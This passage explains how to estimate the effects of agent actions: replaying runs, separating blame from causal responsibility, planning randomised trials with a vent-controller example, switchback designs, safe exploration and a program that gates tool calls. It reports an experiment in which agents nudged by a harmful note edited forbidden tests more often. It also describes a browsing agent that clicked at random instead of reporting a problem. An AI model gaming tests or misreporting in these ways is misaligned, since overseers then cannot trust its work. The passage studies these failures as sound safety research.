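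Exact replay is even harder with a real language model. Shah notes that models on shared servers can give different answers to the same input even when all deliberate randomness is turned off, though a model run on one's own machine with a fixed random seed can reproduce its answers exactly.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also distinguish between changing what an agent remembers and changing what it did. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake and fails ten steps later. If we remove the mistake from its transcript but leave the file missing, we learn how reading about the mistake affected the agent. To find the full effect of the deletion, we have to rerun the agent from before it. The difference can be large. In a benchmark they cite, agents fixed 58.9 percent of linked software bugs when they started from a correct version of the code, and 36.5 percent when they inherited the results of earlier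 repairs.

Shah leaves out tools with real side effects, since nobody can take back an email.

### Causal responsibility and blame

Finding that an action caused an outcome doesn't settle who deserves blame for it. In the invented lawsuit, the drug certainly killed the man, but the manufacturer may have tested it properly and warned him of the risk. Ma and colleagues describe a run in which a coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Replaying the run could show whether fixing either mistake would have made it succeed. Which agent should have acted differently depends on what we expect of coordinating and browsing agents.

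Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given its beliefs. Suppose a controller thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is in a draughty building, where the vent causes every cold hour, and a 10 percent chance that it is in a warm-air building, where the vent causes none. If the room turns cold after the controller opens the vent, its degree of blame is 0.9 in either building, but its causal responsibility is 1 in the draughty building and 0 in the warm-air building.

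This makes ignorance an excuse. A controller that believes its vent is harmless has a degree of blame of zero, and if it never shuts the vent, its log will never contain the evidence to correct that belief. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow us to calculate blame from the beliefs the agent should have had, as with a doctor who prescribes a harmful drug without having read the research on it. A simple controller can't be expected to research draughts, so for the vent we ask what its designer or owner should have found out before letting it run.

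## Designing exploration and interventions that supply the missing data

The owner of the vent controller can find out what a shut vent does by occasionally overruling the controller and keeping the vent shut while carbon dioxide is high. One hour with the vent shut would show little, because the weather might explain whatever happened. A useful trial needs many such hours, and the effects it can reveal depend on how the owner chooses those hours and what the owner measures.

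### Planning a trial

The owner should first name the effect and the alternative. Here the effect is how much an open vent, compared with a shut one, changes the chance that the neighbouring room turns cold within the hour. "Shut" means the flap is closed and the fan is off. Measuring the effect of a whole day without ventilation would need a different trial.

The next task is to list the situations in which the agent never takes the alternative. For the vent controller, the code shows that these are all the hours when carbon dioxide is above 1,000 ppm. A neural network's code contains no such rule, but the owner can give the network the same recorded situation many times and count its choices. If a language-model agent never picks the alternative in 100 independent tries, we can be 95 percent confident that its propensity to pick it in that situation is below 3 percent, though it may be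 zero.

In the listed situations, the program draws a random number before each hour and shuts the vent with a probability of, say, 5 percent. It logs this probability with the action. A fixed schedule is riskier because shutting the vent every 24th hour, for example, would always test the same time of day. If the caretaker picked the hours, the log could become confounded again.

The probability of a shut hour can differ between situations. If only 40 of 1,000 hours are above 2,000 ppm, a probability of 5 percent gives about two shut hours at that level, while 50 percent gives about 20. The analyst then needs the recorded probabilities to weight the hours correctly. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) describes advertising data collected in this way. The system filled each banner with randomly chosen products, favouring some over others, and logged each banner's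 probability so that analysts could evaluate other policies later. According to the paper, such randomisation would cost much more in web search.

The owner also has to measure outcomes that are not part of the agent's reward. The controller earns reward for clean air, so the owner may have to install a thermometer next door before the trial starts. The thermometer should keep recording for several hours after each draw in case the cold arrives late. Measuring many outcomes produces false alarms. If the vent affected none of 20 measured outcomes, about one of their 95 percent confidence intervals would still exclude zero on average, so an unexpected effect needs a second trial to confirm it.

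### The vent trial

Suppose the owner runs the trial for 1,000 hours with high carbon dioxide and keeps the vent shut in 50 of them, chosen at random. The neighbouring room turns cold in 285 of the 950 open hours (30 percent) and in 5 of the 50 shut hours (10 percent). The estimated effect and its 95 percent interval are

$$
0.30-0.10\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{950}+\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{50}}\;=\;0.20\pm 0.09
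$$

Opening the vent therefore adds about 20 percentage points of cold hours, with an interval from 11 to 29. Before the trial, anything from −70 to +30 was possible. (The formula is a little rough with only five cold hours in one group. A method better suited to small counts gives 8 to 26.)

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 shut hours. The table shows how the interval would change with the rate if the shares of cold hours stayed the same. The last column shows how many cold hours the trial would cause if this turned out to be a warm-air building, where every shut hour is cold.

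| Share of hours with the vent shut | Shut hours | 95% interval for the effect | Extra cold hours in a warm-air building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1 to 39 points | 7 |
| 5% | 50 | 11 to 29 points | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 13 to 27 points | 70 |
| 20% | 200 | 15 to 25 points | 140 |
| 50% | 500 | 15 to 25 points | 350 |

Going from 20 to 50 percent barely narrows the interval but more than doubles the possible harm. An owner who can wait could instead stay at 5 percent for 4,000 hours, which also gives 200 shut hours and an interval of 16 to 24. The same choice arises with health apps. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) notes that trials sometimes set probabilities as extreme as 0.1 or 0.9 to protect participants, which makes the estimates noisier.

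A stopping rule can limit the harm further. Suppose the owner ends the trial if the first five hours with the vent shut are all cold. In a warm-air building this always happens, after an average of 3.5 extra cold hours. If the vent had no effect, all five hours would be cold by chance only 0.2 percent of the time.

Part of the trial should continue after the owner has an answer. Suppose the owner reprograms the controller to keep the vent shut up to 1,400 ppm. The new log then has no hours between 1,000 and 1,400 ppm with the vent open, so if the neighbours later replace their heating, nobody will notice that the effect of opening the vent has changed. Opening the vent at random in 5 percent of these hours would keep the estimate current. The new policy may also lead to staler air than any recorded in the old log, so the owner has to draw up the list of untested situations again.

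### Which effects each kind of intervention reveals

Shutting the vent for single hours is only one option. The table compares five kinds of intervention.

| Intervention | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing each action at random | Effects of single actions soon afterwards | Effects of long sequences, slow effects |
| Small random changes to the usual action | The effect of doing slightly more or less | Effects of large changes, thresholds |
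| Random periods of doing nothing | The combined effect of everything the agent does | Which action mattered, effects that outlast the period |
| Switching between two policies | The effect of replacing one policy with the other | Which action mattered, effects that outlast the period |
| Branching from a saved state | Effects of any action or sequence from the same starting point | Anything the simulator or sandbox leaves out |

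Choosing actions at random at every decision gives the best overlap in the situations that occur, but it also changes which situations occur. This is one reason many trials depart from the usual policy for one action at a time. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) uses the term "excursion effect" for the effect of a brief departure from the schedule followed so far.

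An excursion effect depends on the trial's schedule for taking actions. Suppose the neighbouring room turns cold in 30 percent of hours if the vent is open now and was open an hour ago, and in 10 percent of hours otherwise. Opening the vent then raises the chance of a cold room by 20 percentage points after an open hour and has no effect after a shut one. A trial that shuts the vent 5 percent of the time would find an average effect of 19 points, a trial at 50 percent would find 10, and one at 95 percent would find 1. All three estimates are correct for their own schedules. *Discussion of 'Estimating time-varying causal excursion effect in mobile health'* (2021) uses simple examples to show that changing the schedule can even alter the qualitative conclusion. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) presents this dependence as an advantage,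 because the effect indicates whether to take an action more or less often than the current policy does.

Some trials exclude moments when the action would be inappropriate, as HeartSteps does when someone may be driving. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (2025) therefore defines the effect only for moments when the participant is available.

Small changes suit systems in which large ones would be dangerous or expensive. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) proposes slightly raising or lowering the payments a marketplace offers individual suppliers. This shows how participation responds and costs less than trying very different payments across the whole market. The direct response leaves out feedback through the market, so the analyst must account for it separately. *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference* (2020) applies opposite small changes to pairs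 of separate groups, and the difference between the two groups also includes effects that spread within a group.

Such a trial measures a slope at the current policy. *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (2026) shows that data can identify this slope even when they don't identify the effect of a larger change. A slope of zero is therefore weak evidence that an action is harmless. For example, if an owner has already set the vent to minimise complaints, opening it slightly more or less barely affects them, but shutting it could increase them a lot.

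Small changes also need more data. If the room is cold in 30 percent of hours with the vent fully open and 27 percent with it 90 percent open, the difference is only 3 percentage points. Measuring it with the same relative precision as the vent trial would take about 18,000 hours, split equally between the two settings. The owner would still have to assume a straight-line or other relationship between vent opening and cold hours to estimate the effect of shutting the vent completely.

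### Delayed effects and carry-over

Randomising a whole sequence at once is the best way to learn what a long sequence does. Hourly draws at a rate of 5 percent would almost never produce ten shut hours in a row. If the controller makes a single draw each morning and applies it to the whole day, one day in 20 has ten shut hours. These daily draws also provide the data for a side-effect penalty that compares the agent with a day of inaction.

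A switchback experiment alternates the whole system between two policies. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace the design to studies from the 1930s and 1940s that alternated the diets of dairy cows. Online marketplaces now use it because drivers and customers affect one another, so testing two pricing schemes side by side would distort the results for both.

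The main problem is carry-over from one period to the next. Hu and Wager give the example of a ride-hailing company that alternates between sending the nearest driver and planning ahead for future demand. Planning leaves the drivers well placed, so sending the nearest driver works unusually well just after a switch. When planning resumes, it starts with badly placed drivers. Comparing all the recorded hours would therefore underestimate the benefit of planning.

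Suppose a call centre is busy day and night, and the owner switches the vent between open and shut every six hours. In the long run, opening the vent raises the share of cold hours by 20 points, but after each switch the room moves only half of the remaining distance to its new level each hour. Comparing all the open hours with all the shut hours would give an estimated effect of about 13.5 points. Dropping the first three hours after each switch would raise the estimate to about 18.6 points but discard half of the data.

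These dropped hours are called a burn-in period. Hu and Wager prove that without one, the error of a standard switchback experiment shrinks at best in proportion to the cube root of the experiment's length. Making the error ten times smaller then takes about 1,000 times as long, compared with 100 times if there were no carry-over. With well-chosen burn-in periods, an experiment that starts with 1,000 periods needs to run less than 200 times as long.

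The proof assumes that the influence of past actions fades at a steady rate, which rules out effects that build up or persist. If damp air slowly causes mould, dropping three hours of data won't help. The estimate also applies only to conditions like those during the experiment, so a trial in December doesn't show what the vent does in July. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns that the design may be unsuitable when carry-over is large, switching is expensive or the system changes quickly. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of switchback experiments to find out how long carry-over lasts.

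Longer periods reduce carry-over but leave fewer random assignments. A trial that randomizes once a day for 20 days has only 20 assignments, even if the thermometer takes a reading every minute. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) shows that the chance of detecting an effect depends on the length of the periods and the number of hours dropped, so the number of observations alone is a poor guide to it.

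Branching avoids carry-over between the compared actions because each branch starts from the same saved state. It works well for software agents. Shah's replay program can redraw an agent's action, force a particular one, replace a tool's reply, edit the agent's history or change the model from that step on. It also reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions, so a developer can judge how faithful the branches are. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a text transcript isn't enough to restore a state if there are hidden variables, irreversible operations or outside services that change. Branching in a sandbox also can't show how an agent's emails affect people if nobody there reads them.

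### Randomised interventions during agent runs

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applied the equivalent of hourly randomisation to language-model agents. In one experiment, an agent served simulated customers of an online shop. Each time it proposed a tool call, such as cancelling an order, the program either carried out the call directly or first sent it to a reviewer, each with probability 0.5. The reviewer was a stronger model that could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Each agent completed 2,280 runs, ten for each of 228 tasks.

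These data can answer three questions about reviewing a cancellation:

- How much does a review raise the chance of success if later calls continue to get random reviews?
- How much does it help if nobody reviews any later call?
- How much better is a policy that reviews every cancellation and nothing else than one that never reviews anything?

We can answer the first question directly from the random draws. The other two are harder because few runs follow the policies they concern. If an agent makes ten tool calls per run, only one run in 1,024 will have no reviews, on average. Sawarni and colleagues therefore fitted a model of how the effect of a review depends on the agent's history, and their estimates for these two questions are reliable only if that model is right.

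The model was checked by running nine review policies 456 times each. All nine improved the agent's success rate according to both the model and the direct estimates, and the direct estimate fell inside the model's interval for eight of them. This is good evidence for the model in that shop, but it doesn't validate it for every other policy or environment.

Average effects could hide useful differences between types of calls. In a simulated phone, reviewing calls related to time and calculations raised one agent's score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing the calls that construct a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The study examined 49 overlapping groups of calls, so we would expect two or three intervals to exclude zero even if reviews had no effect. Sawarni and colleagues recommend testing the promising groups in separate trials.

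Another experiment tested a harmful intervention. An agent tried to solve programming problems without being allowed to edit their tests, which were contradictory for some problems. After each of its first five failed attempts, it randomly received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break this rule. The analysis covered 1,218 runs.

| When the agent received the harmful note | Increase in rule violations | 95% interval |
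|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 points | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failed attempt | 9.4 points | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| When fewer than half of the tests passed | 0.3 points | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| When at least 80% but not all of the tests passed | 5.7 points | 2.3 to 9.2 |

Watching the agent only under normal conditions could not have revealed this, because nobody would have been sending it such notes. The agents were small models, and stronger ones may react differently. The experiments also randomised what happened to the agent, not what it chose to do, so they identify the effect of reviewing a cancellation but not the effect of the cancellation itself. Finding that would require randomly blocking some cancellations.

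### When exploration can itself cause harm

Letting rooms get cold is acceptable if the agent learns from it, but some actions are too dangerous to test even rarely. If an untried action has a 1 in 50 chance of flooding the building each time, 50 trials have a 64 percent chance of causing at least one flood, however far apart they are.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) observes that most guarantees for exploration assume an agent can get back to any state from any other. Most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly. The paper therefore restricts exploration to policies that let the agent return. This method explored better than standard ones in the paper's tests, which included simulated exploration of Martian terrain. The vent trial is acceptable by this criterion because somebody can reopen the vent, but deleting the only copy of a file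 is not.

Without such restrictions, no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell in advance which is which, so if it tries one, it may be stuck with low reward.

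Their remedy is a mentor who can show the agent what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that the agent's average loss compared with the mentor and the share of steps at which it asks for help both approach zero. The proof assumes that the agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) also leaves exploration to a mentor and proves that its agent eventually does about as well as the mentor or better.

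A mentor can keep an agent safe without teaching it the effects of its actions. If an engineer always tells the controller to open the vent when carbon dioxide is high, the controller learns what to do, but its log still has no records of high carbon dioxide with the vent shut. To estimate the side effects of opening the vent, it would also need the engineer's measurements from other buildings or permission to run a trial.

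### Needing a safety model before testing it

An agent can also explore by starting with actions it knows to be safe and gradually trying others. But to judge whether a new action is safe, it needs a model of that action's effects, and it has no data on the action yet. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) analyse this circularity in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, and call safe exploration "almost impossible" if the environment is completely unknown. Their method starts with a rough model that gives a set of possible results for every action, and allows only actions from which the agent can stay safe under all of those possibilities. The agent collects data on these actions, uses it to narrow the sets of possible results, and then works out which further actions meet the same condition.

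The safe set provably can't grow unless data from inside it reduce the uncertainty about actions outside it. Reducing that uncertainty requires an assumption about how quickly results can change between similar actions.

Suppose carbon dioxide must stay below 2,050 ppm. With the vent fully open, it reaches 1,000 ppm, and the owner knows that closing the vent by another 10 percentage points changes the level by at most 200 ppm. At 50 percent open, the level can't exceed 2,000 ppm, so the owner can safely test that opening. If the test gives only 1,400 ppm, the owner can safely test 20 percent. If that gives 1,700 ppm, the level with the vent shut could still reach 2,100 ppm, which is too high. But if another test at 5 percent gives 1,850 ppm, the level with the vent shut can't exceed 1,950 ppm, so the owner can safely shut it.

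But if the true change were 400 ppm per 10 points, the first test could have reached 3,000 ppm. The owner had to assume a limit on the rate of change before collecting the data that might refute it. The same kind of assumption narrows the range for an unseen effect, but here a mistake can cause an accident as well as a wrong estimate.

The method can also stop too early. Suppose carbon dioxide would exceed 2,050 ppm with the vent 30 percent open but stay at 1,500 ppm with it shut, because people open the windows when the vent is shut. Shutting the vent is safe, but the owner can't get there by small safe steps. Yang and colleagues note that some actions outside the final safe set can remain untestable unless the owner knows more about the system.

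Other methods rely on a cautious policy as a backup. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let an agent try a new action only if

$$
\text{harm so far}+\text{worst expected harm from this action and then the backup}<\text{budget}
$$

Suppose the budget is 10 units of harm and the agent has caused 6. If the pessimistic forecast for a new action is 3, the agent may try it, but if the forecast is 5, the backup policy takes over. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected harm stays within the budget throughout learning. They also tested the method in simulators and on real hardware. The guarantee requires a backup policy that is already safe, known limits on how quickly outcomes change, and a model with correct uncertainty estimates.

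In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw several possible models of the environment and choose actions that satisfy the safety limits in all of them. This is a practical substitute for checking every possible model, and it worked on real robots. But if the models come from a narrow log and none of their predictions depend on the action, they will all predict that an untried action is as safe as the usual one. The designers then need varied data or prior knowledge to get models whose predictions differ where the action's effect is uncertain.

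These methods protect only against harms that someone has written into the limits. A method that limits carbon dioxide, for example, can keep the air safe while the neighbours get too cold. The methods also leave gaps in the data by design, because wherever the backup always takes over, the log contains only the backup's action. More exploration under the same rules won't identify the effect of any other action there.

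### A program that can ask for an experiment

An agent with many possible actions needs a rule for deciding which untested ones to try. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) proposes a program that checks every tool call before a language-model agent carries it out. The program has a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, including any hidden common causes. It uses the graph to decide whether the existing data identify the effect of the proposed action, then gives one of four verdicts.

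| Effect according to the graph | Further condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | Probably beneficial and cheap enough | Execute |
| Identified | Not clearly beneficial, or too costly | Reject |
| Not identified | Reversible and cheap | Experiment |
| Not identified | Irreversible or costly | Abstain |

For example, suppose an agent proposes adding an index to a database to speed it up. The graph shows that only read and write volumes influence both the decision to add an index and the speed. After adjusting for these, the program estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower 95 percent confidence limit of 2.85, so it allows the action. If the graph included a hidden common cause, the program would request an experiment.

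Rovai tested the program on 1,890 simulated decisions and found no case in which it wrongly allowed a harmful action. In 840 of them, a strong hidden cause made harmful actions look helpful and helpful ones look harmful. The program was right 85 percent of the time and earned an average score of 2.23, compared with 2.76 for perfect knowledge and 0.99 for never acting. When Rovai removed the option to experiment, the program's score fell to 0.99, so its entire gain over never acting came from the experiments.

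Those experiments were unrealistically easy because the benchmark gave the program data from a perfect randomised trial. A real agent would have to run the trial, wait for the results and accept any harm.

In theory, the probability of allowing a harmful action is at most 5 percent, but this guarantee depends on the program's causal graph being correct, which the program assumes. Rovai tested errors in the graph by marking some measured causes as hidden, but this only makes the program more cautious. The dangerous error is omitting a hidden common cause from the graph, because the program would then treat a confounded estimate as sound.

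The guarantee also assumes overlap, which the rules for the four verdicts don't check. For example, carbon dioxide is the only thing that influences the vent controller's choice, so a correct graph implies that adjusting for carbon dioxide is enough. Given a long log, a regression would extend a straight line from the low-carbon-dioxide hours into the gap and produce an estimate with a narrow interval. The program would then give the same verdict on shutting the vent in the draughty building and the warm-air building, and if it allowed the action, it would be wrong in the warm-air building. Counting how often each action occurs in each situation would reveal the gap. The right verdict would then be to experiment, since shutting a vent for an hour does little harm and can be reversed.
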